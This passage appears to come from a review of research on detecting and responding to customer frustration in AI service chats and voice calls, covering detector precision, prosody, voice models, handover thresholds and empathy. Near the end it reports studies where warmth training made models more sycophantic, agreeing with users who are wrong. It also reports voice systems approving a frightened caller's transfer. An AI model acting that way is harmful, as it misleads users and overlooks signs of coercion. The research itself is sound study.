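The same detector had a precision of 0.74 in the study because about a third of the conversations there were frustrated. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed the same elsewhere, precision would fall quickly as frustration became rarer:

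| Share of conversations frustrated | Correct alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 317 | 114 | 74% |
| 10% | 96 | 153 | 39% |
| 5% | 48 | 162 | 23% |
| 1% | 10 | 168 | 5% |

To keep a precision of 74% when 5% of customers are frustrated, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 17% to below 2%. GPT-4o with two examples came fairly close, flagging only 3% of calm conversations. In the same service, it would raise 33 correct alarms and about 29 false ones, a precision of 54%, but it would miss 17 frustrated customers, compared with the detector's two. Its macro-F1 was slightly lower, but many companies might still prefer it, depending on what the assistant does when an alarm goes off.

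It is hard to know what share of customers are frustrated. In 24 of the clinical calls, patients were frustrated in 11.5% of their turns, but Michael and colleagues had picked calls that were likely to contain frustration. The figure also counts turns rather than calls, and a call would count as frustrated even if only one turn in ten was. A company that wants to know its own rate would have to label a random sample of its conversations.

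### Searching the logs afterwards

Companies can also look for dissatisfaction after a conversation ends. This is too late to help that customer, but it can help the company find what caused the problem, such as an outdated price list or a confusing instruction.

Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system of this kind from Amazon. A language model receives the complete record of a conversation, including the assistant's reasoning and the files it looked up, and searches for eight signals:

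- the user corrects the assistant, rephrases a misunderstood request, asks for clarification, or repeats a request;
- the user expresses negative feelings or gives up;
- the conversation drifts away from what the user wanted;
- one of the assistant's tools fails, for example a database search.

For each signal, the model supplies a quotation as evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary software multiplies the confidence by a fixed weight: 1.0 for corrections and tool failures, 0.8 for rephrasing, clarification and repetition, and 0.5 for the rest. A conversation goes on to the next stage if its highest result is at least 0.7, or if a tool failed. A complaint such as "This isn't helpful" can't trigger an investigation on its own, because its result is at most 0.5. The designers evidently trust a correction much more than a complaint, which is reasonable if the aim is to find out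 what went wrong.

Next, a model works backwards from the assistant's final answer to find the step that introduced the error. A second model then opens the files involved and proposes a change, which a person reviews. In tests on 60 failed conversations, the system identified the faulty step 72.7% of the time and proposed the right kind of change to the right file 82% of the time.

The detector made no mistakes on 75 conversations, 60 of which contained dissatisfaction. A plain prompt that asked whether the user was dissatisfied, with no list of signals, did equally well. But all 75 conversations were synthetic, and the dissatisfied users openly corrected the assistant, which makes them far easier to spot than someone who says "thanks anyway". Only 15 of the conversations were calm, and a perfect result on so few is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 18%, about the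 same as GPT-4o's on the bookings.

It is plausible that users notice faults that a model can't find in the assistant's answer alone, which gives companies a reason to look for users' reactions even when a model could grade the answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) used a language model to extract corrections, complaints and repeated requests from real chats, then had other models revise the answers with and without this feedback. The feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. A model that compared the revisions often failed to prefer the one that had fixed the problem. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model also judged whether each problem was fixed, and on the real chats it agreed only weakly with a human checker (a kappa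 of 0.24).

Log searches can cover far more conversations than people could read. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had a model label 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found friction in 49.7% of them. They define friction as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, including the user's own vague requests, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people were frustrated. In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to solve the problem, most often by correcting the assistant or supplying what was missing. This fits with the failure of keyword lists, since users who are trying to fix a problem have little reason to swear.

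The labels have had only light testing. Shao and colleagues checked each one against ten conversations and adjusted the instructions until the model's accuracy rose from 56% to 100%. The method also misses users who leave the chat.

### Noticing it in time

A live detector must decide after each message whether to raise an alarm or wait, using only the conversation so far, while a log search can take hours and use the whole conversation, including its ending. The booking scores for GPT-4o and Llama come from complete conversations, so they probably overstate how well the same models would do halfway through a call. A detector that waits for more evidence may also raise the alarm too late for help to work well. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that in a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, human help worked much less well once bad feeling had built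 up.

Evidence that a conversation is failing tends to appear late. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed conversation was to its failure. In customer-support chats, only 4.7% of turns got a high rating, and the first of these came on average 73% of the way through. In appointment bookings, the first came 84% of the way through, or around the tenth turn of twelve.

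Baidya and colleagues also compared two kinds of live monitor. One uses a large language model to estimate, after every turn, how likely the conversation is to fail. With GPT-5.2, each check cost between one and three cents and took about three seconds, a long pause on a phone call if the reply has to wait for the check. The other is a small program trained on past conversations and their outcomes, without labels for individual turns. On the support chats and bookings, it cost less than a thousandth of a cent per check and took under 40 milliseconds. At its most accurate setting, it was correct on about 81% of bookings, compared with 73% for the best large model, and both were correct on 87% of support chats.

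These monitors predict failure, which is easier to record than frustration but isn't the same thing. A customer may not mind when a booking fails because the salon is full, but may be annoyed at having to ask three times for an evening slot, even after getting it.

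## Detecting frustration in the voice

A transcript leaves out pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, which linguists call prosody, so a caller's "After six" reads the same whether it was said brightly, wearily or through clenched teeth. It can also omit words. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, ran 150 test calls through Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, and none of the filler words or repetitions added to the recordings appeared in the text.

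People can hear some of the frustration that a transcript leaves out. In the eye-clinic calls that Michael and colleagues studied, models given only a transcript missed nearly all the frustrated one-word turns. Three annotators listened to recordings of a subset of those calls and agreed unanimously on 75% of the one-word turns, almost as often as on turns of eleven words or more (79%).

### The first call-centre detectors

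Engineers have been trying to use this evidence for more than twenty years. For *Prosody-Based Automatic Detection of Annoyance and Frustration in Human-Computer Dialog* (2002), Ang, Dhillon and colleagues used 837 calls to experimental systems for booking air travel. Students labelled each of the 21,899 utterances, and software measured its vowel lengths, speaking rate, pauses, pitch and loudness. The software compared the pitch with the caller's own range, which it could estimate almost as well from the first five utterances as from the whole call. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the measurements, then learned to separate annoyed or frustrated utterances from the rest.

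Guessing would have scored 50% on this test. The words alone scored 65.6% and prosody alone 71.1%. Adding whether the caller was repeating or correcting something raised the score to 75.2%, slightly above the 72.6% agreement between labellers. Slow speech, long vowels, high pitch and a raised voice all went with frustration, but exaggerated pronunciation didn't help detect it. *Acoustic correlates of user response to error in human-computer dialogues*, which used data from the same project, also found that maximum pitch and pitch range were the clearest signs of a reaction to an error.

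The callers weren't planning real trips, and the labellers chose "annoyed" or "frustrated" only about 9% of the time when someone was speaking. If the detector were right 75% of the time both on those utterances and on the rest, about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

Lee and Narayanan (2005), in *Toward Detecting Emotions in Spoken Dialogs*, used calls from real customers of a commercial phone system. They built one classifier for sound, one for words, and one for what the caller was doing, such as rejecting an answer or repeating a request, and averaged the three results. This improved on sound alone by 40.7% for men and 36.4% for women. The third classifier added almost nothing to the other two, presumably because a caller who rejects an answer usually says "no".

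In *How to Find Trouble in Communication*, Batliner and colleagues (2003) found that prosody on its own became less reliable as the setting became more realistic, and proposed combining it with other signs, such as repetition. Later researchers often returned to using acted speech. *Unrequited Emotions* (2026) lists studies that gave call screening as a purpose but tested their methods on actors.

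### From the feeling to the response

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps explain where a detector can fail. A listener can't observe a speaker's feeling directly and has to infer it from cues, which may convey it well or badly. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, divide this process into three links. The feeling has to be *expressed* in the sound, *perceived* by the listener and *used* in the response. For example, a customer's irritation might raise their pitch, and the clerk might notice and apologise. If any link breaks, the clerk carries on as before, and an observer can't tell which link broke.

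Luo and colleagues tested all three links on the same recordings. They started with 353 tasks from standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and following instructions. A language model wrote a neutral spoken version of each task and a frustrated version that asked for the same thing. The frustrated version of one mathematics problem, for example, included the complaint "can you just actually read this carefully and handle it properly this time?" A speech synthesiser read each version in a calm voice and in an irritated one, using the same speaker for all four clips. The full collection, called VoxAffect, has 1,412 clips.

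The frustration was audible but subtle. As a check, ten people listened to neutrally worded 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks. They labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the calm ones as frustrated. Overall, 65.3% of their judgements were right.

Eight voice-native models then received every clip twice, once to solve the task and once to ignore the words and label the voice as neutral or frustrated.

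| Wording | Voice | Clips labelled frustrated, range across eight models | Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Calm | 0–2.5% | 84.2% |
| Neutral | Frustrated | 0–3.1% | 84.5% |
| Frustrated | Calm | 40–75% | 83.3% |
| Frustrated | Frustrated | 41–77% | 83.0% |

The models' labels tracked the wording of the excerpts, although the instructions were to ignore it. Frustrated wording raised the share of "frustrated" labels by 42 to 60 percentage points for the models, compared with 13 points for human listeners on the same excerpts.

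The models might have detected the difference between the voices but set a high threshold for calling anyone frustrated. To check, Luo and colleagues gave two of them both neutrally worded clips of a task and asked which sounded more frustrated. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 50% of the time and MiMo-V2.6-Pro 53%, which is about chance. Gemini chose the second clip in 94% of the trials. The human listeners had one advantage over the models because they heard over a hundred clips in a sitting and could get used to the range of voices.

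Strong emotion was much easier to detect. Seven of the eight models labelled between 73% and 100% of clips of actors speaking angrily as frustrated, and none of the 96 calm clips. The eighth, Muse Spark 1.3, labelled only 21% of the angry clips as frustrated. The strength of the emotion may not fully explain why these clips were easier. They also used human speakers, expressed anger, and contained one sentence each instead of a whole task.

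### Where the signal goes

Two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiMo-Audio-7B, are open, so Luo and colleagues could examine their internal workings. In both, an audio encoder converts the sound into lists of numbers, which a language model then processes through many layers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers at one point in this process, here to tell the frustrated voice from the calm one. If the probe succeeds on new clips, the information is present at that point, whether or not the model uses it.

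The score was the share of pairs in which the probe rated the frustrated clip higher than the calm one. But the frustrated clip was also the shorter one in 234 of the 353 pairs, so a probe that had learned only to pick the shorter clip would be right 66% of the time. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the accuracy on the pairs where the frustrated clip was shorter and on those where it was longer:

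*A* = ½(*A*<sub>shorter</sub> + *A*<sub>longer</sub>)

A probe that always picked the shorter clip would score 1 on the first group and 0 on the second, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing.

| Where the probe looked | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiMo-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the audio encoder | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Last stage before the language model | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Language model, while processing the sound (middle layer) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
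| Language model, at the point of answering (last layer) | 0.61 | 0.54 |

MiMo-Audio loses information about the voice mostly at an early stage, when it compresses the sound into codes for its language model. By the time the model answers, the probe does no better than chance. It is less certain that Qwen2.5-Omni loses this information, because the margins of error for 0.67 and 0.61 overlap. Some information about the voice was still available when Qwen2.5-Omni answered, yet it labelled none of the 353 frustrated voices with neutral wording as frustrated.

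The signal was never strong. A probe that used 18 ordinary measurements, such as pitch and loudness, also scored 0.67. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for prosody, emotion and voice quality in general. The audio encoders in that study captured this information well, but the models often didn't use it.

In the quarter of tasks whose two voices differed most, the frustrated voice raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of "frustrated" labels by 9 points when the wording was also frustrated, but did not change it when the wording was neutral. An assistant built on such a model would therefore be most likely to detect annoyance in a customer's voice when the customer had already expressed it in words.

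### Why an unchanged answer does not show robustness

The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on accuracy for seven of the eight models, and frustrated wording changed no model's accuracy by more than four points. But accuracy would also hold steady if a model didn't notice the frustration, so these results don't show how well a model would cope with frustration it did notice.

Luo and colleagues therefore combine the two measurements. They count frustration as perceived if it raises the rate of "frustrated" labels by more than 10 points. They count behaviour as changed if accuracy moves by more than 5 points and the margin of error excludes zero. This gives four regimes:

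| Regime | Perceived? | Accuracy changes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine robustness | Yes | No | Frustrated wording: Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 70% of the calm-voiced clips frustrated, and its accuracy fell by 0.6 points |
| Affect-driven drift | Yes | Yes | No model met both thresholds; Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite came closest, losing 3.9 points with frustrated wording |
| Unperceived invariance | No | No | Frustrated voice: Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 0.8% of clips frustrated, and its accuracy rose by 0.6 points |
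| Unperceived sensitivity | No | Yes | Frustrated voice: MiMo-V2.6-Flash labelled 1.7% of clips frustrated, but its accuracy rose by 7.7 points |

All eight models were genuinely robust to frustrated wording. With the frustrated voice, seven showed unperceived invariance, meaning that their answers stayed the same but they did not detect the frustration. The exception was MiMo-V2.6-Flash. When asked which observation had helped Darwin form his theory, it answered incorrectly in response to the calm voice and correctly in response to the frustrated one, though it labelled both voices neutral. Nobody has explained the improvement, which disappeared when the wording was also frustrated.

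A salon that wants its prices and rules to stay the same for angry callers could test an assistant with calm and angry recordings of the same request. If the decisions match, the assistant may be fair, or it may not have detected the anger. In the second case, a later version that is better at detecting tone might start giving discounts to people who shout. The salon would have to repeat the test with each new version and check each time whether the model can detect the anger.

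Good service also takes more than steady decisions. A clerk who notices annoyance would normally change the manner of the reply. On the tasks with free-form answers, neither frustrated wording nor a frustrated voice detectably changed the length of any of the eight models' replies or how often they used phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand". However, the instruction was to "answer the audio task exactly", which leaves little room for sympathy.

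The experiment is well controlled, but it differs from a real service call. All the speech was English and came from one synthesiser, which produced only mild frustration even when instructed to sound "strongly frustrated". Each task was a single request, so the assistant had done nothing to annoy anyone and had no earlier turns to compare the voice with. Stronger or more natural frustration might be easier to detect, and even people missed 44% of the frustrated voices.

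### Real callers

Michael and colleagues' clinic calls fill part of this gap, because the patients and their frustration were real. The researchers tested five models on the audio and the transcript of each turn in separate runs. When the instructions said to listen for delivery, two Gemini 2.5 models did 3 points better with audio than with text, though this difference is within the margin of error. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did 3.5 points worse with audio, and two small open models did about 9 and 11 points worse.

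Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on short answers. When instructed to listen to the delivery, it caught 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns from the sound, but it also mislabeled 77 calm turns as frustrated, for a precision of 23%. With a general instruction that didn't mention delivery, it caught only four. Gemini 3.8 Flash caught four even when instructed to listen, so a company that upgraded from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash could lose most of this ability without noticing.

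The models received each turn on its own, so unlike the annotators, they couldn't compare it with the patient's usual voice. Adding up to six earlier turns didn't help the models that worked from sound, and it made them worse on short turns.

Training classifiers on the clinic recordings didn't solve the problem of short turns either. The best classifier matched the best language model overall, with a balanced accuracy of 71.6%. But in 24 of the 30 calls, it missed all 18 frustrated one-word turns.

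The clinic calls also support the old warning that acted emotion is easier to detect than real emotion. Three of the models scored about 8 points lower on the calls than on acted recordings with turns of similar length. Reducing the acted recordings to telephone quality made little difference, so the phone line probably didn't cause the gap.

There is much less evidence from other languages. *VoxEmo* (2026), an emotion recognition benchmark, cites collections of emotional speech in Thai, Polish, Amharic, Persian and Bangla, among others. Such collections can help developers train a detector, but they don't show how speakers of those languages sound when a booking assistant has just ignored them.

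### When the tone should change the action

An assistant should give the same answer to a mathematics problem whatever the caller's mood. In other conversations, the right action depends on how the caller sounds, and an assistant that follows only the words will get it wrong.

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems on calls of this kind. In one, a customer authorised a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, a possible sign of coercion. The systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs. In another, a caller agreed to volunteer in a mocking tone, and all four systems signed the caller up every time, despite instructions to listen for sincerity. Three of the four could usually identify the fear or sarcasm when asked directly, so they failed at the third link of the lens model.

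Stronger instructions helped in some cases. When instructed not to approve a transfer on the words alone if the voice suggested pressure, the systems escalated the frightened caller's transfer in 15 of 20 runs. With a similar instruction about insincere volunteers, they turned the sarcastic caller down in only one of 20 runs. Benchmark rankings may not reveal this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live narrowly leads *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) at recognising when tone changes the meaning of an apparent confirmation, yet without the extra instruction it approved the frightened caller's transfer in all five runs.

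Mangla's test is broader, covering 28 systems and 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes the correct action. When the sound called for a protective step, the systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They took an unnecessary protective step on 12% of ordinary calls. The four leading systems followed the words on 6% of calls with acute alarm, such as panic, but on 52% of calls with quieter states, such as confusion, resignation and sarcasm. They treated these feelings differently even when they had identified them correctly. Mangla put anger at the assistant in the second group, and customer frustration probably belongs there too. Mangla chose the groups after seeing the results, so the grouping needs to be tested on new data.

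The leading systems did much better when their instructions stated what to do about a caller's feelings. In those scenarios, hearing the call gave them a clear advantage over a system that had only a transcript. When the instructions didn't include such a rule, hearing an emotional call gave them no detectable advantage.

Another remedy is to have the model put what it detects into words before it acts. In *Hear2Act*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) simulated customers with needs they hadn't mentioned. A traveller who wants a daytime flight, for example, might respond to an overnight one with a hesitant "That could work...". Adding the audio to the transcript raised the rate at which two small open models found the best option from only 14.3% to 15.1%. When the models first wrote down whether the customer sounded satisfied, the rate rose to 39.6%. Giving them the correct answer instead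 raised it to 40.5%, so their own judgments provided nearly all the benefit of correct ones.

One of those two models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, told satisfied customers from unsatisfied ones with 85% accuracy in Liu and colleagues' recordings. The same model labelled none of Luo and colleagues' frustrated voices as frustrated when the wording was neutral. It most likely did better on Liu and colleagues' recordings because the signal was clearer, since human listeners got 92% of those clips right, compared with 65.3% of Luo and colleagues'.

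Mangla tried a similar remedy on Gemini 3.7 Flash and found almost no gain. The model had to describe the caller's voice in a sentence before acting. On emotional calls where it still acted on the words instead of the voice, its description was usually too mild, such as "stressed and weary" for a sobbing caller. Liu and colleagues had asked a narrower question, whether the customer was satisfied with the offer, and the assistant could use the answer directly to decide whether to keep looking.

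## Deciding what to do about a frustrated user

Detecting frustration helps a customer only if the assistant acts on it. Suppose a customer returned a faulty £40 kettle and asked for a refund to the card they paid with. Twelve days later they write to the shop's assistant: "Still no refund. I've had to buy another kettle and I've just switched banks, so I could really do with the money." The shop sent the refund on the third day, but to an account the customer had closed. The assistant can trace payments and resend them to the original card, but only a human worker can send money to a different account.

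To help this customer, the assistant has to get five things right, and it can fail at each of them:

1. Noticing, without a prompt, that something is wrong. The assistant fails if it treats the message as a routine enquiry and replies that refunds take five working days.
2. Finding the cause. It fails if it apologises for a slow bank, when the real cause is the closed account.
3. Inferring the aim. It fails if it offers a new kettle, because the customer has already bought one and wants the money.
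4. Choosing an act within its authority. It fails if it promises to pay the new account, which it has no power to do. Resending the money to the old card is within its power but would fail too.
5. Checking whether the act helped. The assistant passes the case to a worker, the customer types "ok thanks", and the assistant marks the case as solved. The worker then mistypes the account number, the payment bounces, and nobody notices.

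An assistant needs to be good at all five of these steps. If it got each one right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

The last step is easy to neglect because customers seldom report back. In the Alibaba data used in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, customers rated only 17% of service chats, but after 43% of chats they contacted the company again about the same issue within a week. An assistant that assumed a problem was solved because the customer said nothing more would often be wrong.

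### Noticing without being asked

Most tests of frustration detectors ask the model whether the customer is frustrated. A working assistant usually gets only the customer's message. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) measured how much this difference matters for a related problem, detecting implicit conflicts, where a user's new message clashes with an earlier requirement and the user doesn't say they have changed their mind. In one example, a user asks for a trip suitable for a wife and children, then adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The kettle customer creates a similar conflict by asking for a refund to a card and later mentioning a change of bank.

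The researchers tested 16 models on 60 implicit conflicts built from real chatbot conversations. In one test, the models answered the user, and another model judged whether each answer recognised the conflict. In the other, the models had to classify the user's message as normal, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict.

| Model | Conflicts recognised when answering | Conflicts recognised when classifying |
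|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 31.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Average of all 16 | 19.8% | 25.0% |

Asking the models to look for conflicts raised the average number they found from 12 of 60 to 15. Eleven models improved and five got worse, including GPT-5.5, which fell from 18 to 7. GPT-5.5 may often raise a possible problem in its answer but seldom label the message a conflict. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a model that does badly at classification will also miss the problem in conversation, or the reverse.

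When models missed a conflict, they often labelled the message as normal. In their stated reasons, they usually overlooked the two clashing requirements that caused the problem.

The answering test included only messages with a conflict, so an assistant that questioned every message would have got a perfect score. Some of the conflicts are also debatable, since the parents in the example may have booked a babysitter. A short question is therefore a better response to a suspected conflict than a refusal or a silent correction.

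Training a model to spot implicit conflicts helped far more than asking it to. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 2,487 synthetic examples. Its recall on the full benchmark of 127 implicit conflicts rose from 12.6% to 84.1%, compared with 55.1% for the best untrained model. A company could run such a model alongside its assistant as a monitor, though the assistant would still have to respond sensibly to the warning.

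### When to transfer the customer

Once the assistant has found the problem, it can fix it, explain it, ask a question or hand the customer to a human. Some written policies leave the customer's mood out of this choice. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, includes a telecom policy that requires a transfer if the agent can't handle the request and forbids it otherwise. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), set in a fictional bank, a customer has to ask four times for a human if the agent can handle the request. This rule saves staff time, but it could easily frustrate a customer who was calm the first time they asked.

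A company that wants to take frustration into account has to decide how sure the assistant should be before it transfers a customer to a human. Let *p* be the probability that the customer is frustrated, and assume for now that frustrated customers need a human and others don't. Let *C*<sub>f</sub> be the loss from a needless transfer, such as the worker's time and the customer's wait, and *C*<sub>m</sub> the loss from missing a frustrated customer.

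If the assistant transfers the customer, the transfer is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>f</sub>. If it carries on, the expected cost is *pC*<sub>m</sub>. Transferring is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*C*<sub>f</sub> < *pC*<sub>m</sub>,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>f</sub> / (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *C*<sub>m</sub>).

Suppose a needless transfer costs £6 and failing to transfer a frustrated user costs £30 (both figures are invented). The threshold is 6/36, or about 17%, so the assistant should transfer anyone whose chance of being frustrated is higher than that. If failing to transfer a frustrated user costs only £12, the threshold rises to 6/18, or about 33%.

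In a service where 5% of customers are frustrated, GPT-4o's alarms are right 23% of the time. If a missed case does the higher level of harm, the assistant should transfer the customer, even though the alarm is probably false. At the lower level, it should carry on with the conversation. So two companies using the same detector could both be right, even if one transfers the customer and the other doesn't.

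Both companies might do better to ask something first, such as "Shall I get someone who can sort this out, or would you like me to keep trying?" Suppose the question costs £1 in time and patience. Suppose also that 80% of frustrated customers choose the human, as do 10% of the others. If the missed case costs £30, the expected cost of asking is

1 + (0.23 × 0.20 × 30) + (0.77 × 0.10 × 6) = £2.84.

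| Expected cost per alarm | Missed case costs £30 | Missed case costs £12 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer at once | £4.62 | £4.62 |
| Carry on | £6.90 | £2.76 |
| Ask first | £2.84 | £2.01 |

Asking is the best option in both cases because the customer's answer greatly changes the chance that they are frustrated. That chance rises to about 70% if they choose the human and falls to about 6% if they don't, so both companies should do the same thing once they have the answer.

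These costs don't justify asking every customer. Without an alarm, a customer in this service has about a 5% chance of being frustrated. Even if a missed case costs £30, carrying on would cost £1.50 on average and asking would cost £1.87. The £1 is also too low for a customer who has already answered the question. Someone who has typed "after six" twice would probably find "What time suits you?" worse than no question at all.

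The rule is for ordinary service. It doesn't override a legal right to speak to a human, and people in crisis need a separate protocol. It also depends on *p* being realistic, which a company can check by counting how many customers with a given score turn out to be frustrated. One message often provides too little evidence. The service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps running counts over the conversation, so a single message can suggest a transfer, but fixed rules based on those counts determine whether it happens.

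### A transfer may come too late

An experiment Alibaba ran on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024 gives reason to doubt the assumption, behind the threshold above, that a human solves the problem. The company randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The study covered 680,676 chats. The AI agent shortened chats and had little effect on repeat contacts, but customers gave noticeably lower ratings to the kinds of chat it handled.

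Software passed a chat to the supervising worker if the issue was beyond the agent or if the customer expressed frustration or dissatisfaction. Workers could also step in on their own judgement. Workers preserved service quality when the problem was technical but were less effective when it was emotional. With frustrated customers, they sent fewer messages, contributed a smaller share of the conversation, and did less to seek information or offer solutions. When they stepped in early on their own judgement, they kept up their effort better and quality fell less.

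Alibaba randomised the workers but not the reasons for the transfers, so the frustrated customers may have had harder problems. Pay may also have contributed. Workers were apparently paid by volume for enquiries the AI could handle, without the quality bonus they earned on other chats. But the same terms covered the technical transfers, so pay alone can't explain the difference.

If a human prevents only a share *e* of the cost of a missed case, the threshold becomes

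*p* > *C*<sub>f</sub> / (*C*<sub>f</sub> + *eC*<sub>m</sub>).

With costs of £6 and £30 and an *e* of 0.5, the threshold rises from 1/6 to 2/7, or about 29%, so the 23% alarm no longer justifies an immediate transfer. Waiting for more evidence can backfire because *e* may fall while *p* rises.

Companies may have an incentive to let chatbots delay the transfer to a human worker. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a mathematical model of service channels, assumes that a chatbot's time costs almost nothing, so the bot makes every attempt its developers programmed before it gives up. The model also assumes that the bot can make only a cold transfer, in which the customer arrives without an introduction. A current language model could presumably write the worker a summary. Two sentences about the closed account would save the kettle customer from telling the story again.

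A human who answers too quickly can also cause trouble. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long field experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, with 138 service workers and more than 250,000 conversations. Some workers received suggested replies from an AI system and answered 22% faster. Very fast replies made customers who had come from a failed chatbot suspect they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their mood. But making people wait on purpose seems a poor remedy. A worker could instead begin with a detail the bot had missed, although the experiment doesn't show whether this would work.

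### Whether sympathy helps

In the classic experiment on how a computer should respond to frustration, *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) had 70 people play a dull treasure-hunting game for five minutes, with a chance to win $100. For about half of them, the game froze nine times, supposedly because of a slow network, while the clock kept running. The freezes took up 81 of the 300 seconds, and most came near the end. The players whose game froze reported significantly more frustration than the others.

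Everyone then answered one of three questionnaires on the computer:

- One ignored the player's feelings and gave no chance to report the delays.
- One let players vent by asking about the delays and how they felt, but didn't respond to what they said.
- One asked how frustrated the player was and responded. It restated the feeling, asked if it had got this right, expressed empathy, and apologised "for its part in giving you a crummy experience".

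All three questionnaires used friendly language and took about the same time. Each of the six combinations of questionnaire and game was assigned to a group of 11 or 12 people. Everyone then played again without delays. They had to play for three minutes and could go on for up to 20. The researchers took longer play as a sign of relief.

Players who had suffered delays went on to play for an average of 967 seconds if they received the sympathetic response, 698 seconds if the computer ignored their feelings, and 540 seconds if they vented. Klein and colleagues found that the advantage of the sympathetic response was statistically significant, but the difference between venting and being ignored was not. A program that asks customers how they feel and then does nothing with the answer may therefore be no better than one that never asks.

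It is less clear that sympathy relieved frustration. Sympathy also lengthened play among people who had no delays, so it may instead have made players like the computer more or feel obliged to it. *Computer Response to User Frustration* (Klein, 1999), a thesis on the same experiment, reports no effect on how satisfied players said they were after the second game. The program also didn't have to detect frustration, because the players had rated their own.

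The experiment also can't show whether sympathy helps while a problem remains unsolved, because the delays had stopped before anyone played again. Klein argued that fixing a fault is rarely enough, since a frustrated person still feels bad and may concentrate and remember less well. That is a good reason to offer sympathy along with a solution, but it doesn't justify leaving the solution out.

Zhang and Narayandas' experiment comes closer to testing this. The suggested replies made workers' messages more informative, more focused on solutions and, above all, more empathetic. The suggestions noticeably improved the mood of customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, perhaps because workers could find out why and offer an alternative. But according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they barely improved the mood of customers with repeat complaints. Those complaints came from operational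 faults, such as recurring delivery problems, that messages couldn't fix.

The suggestions changed speed and content along with empathy, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of empathy. A cleaner test would vary the apology and the repair separately. Until someone runs one, it seems reasonable to keep the apology short and put the effort into the repair.

### Warmth and accuracy

A developer might want a model to always sound warm, so that it doesn't have to judge when sympathy is due. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) report a possible drawback. They had a language model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general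 knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) published the final version in *Nature* under a milder title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger did not significantly change the increase, which matters for customer service because anger is closer to frustration than sadness is. Warmth training would therefore probably add about as many errors with angry customers as with calm ones.

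To check whether any training would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues disagree about the cause in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained three small models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm ones. On the tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods and medical questions that both studies used, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. They blame the declines on the mismatch between long chats in the training data and short factual questions in the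 tests.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues tried cold replies only on larger models and didn't try the original replies. Shi and colleagues did try the original replies, but only on models of about eight billion parameters, which may be easier to damage. What happens when a large model trains on the original replies is still unknown.

In their reply, Shi and colleagues found that most of the losses from training for warmth shrank or disappeared when the training data better matched the tests. But the warm models still did 9 to 23 points worse on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. In all three cases, models trained on the same questions with a tone suited to each question, such as firm for corrections and warm for emotional support, did better on this test than the warm models.

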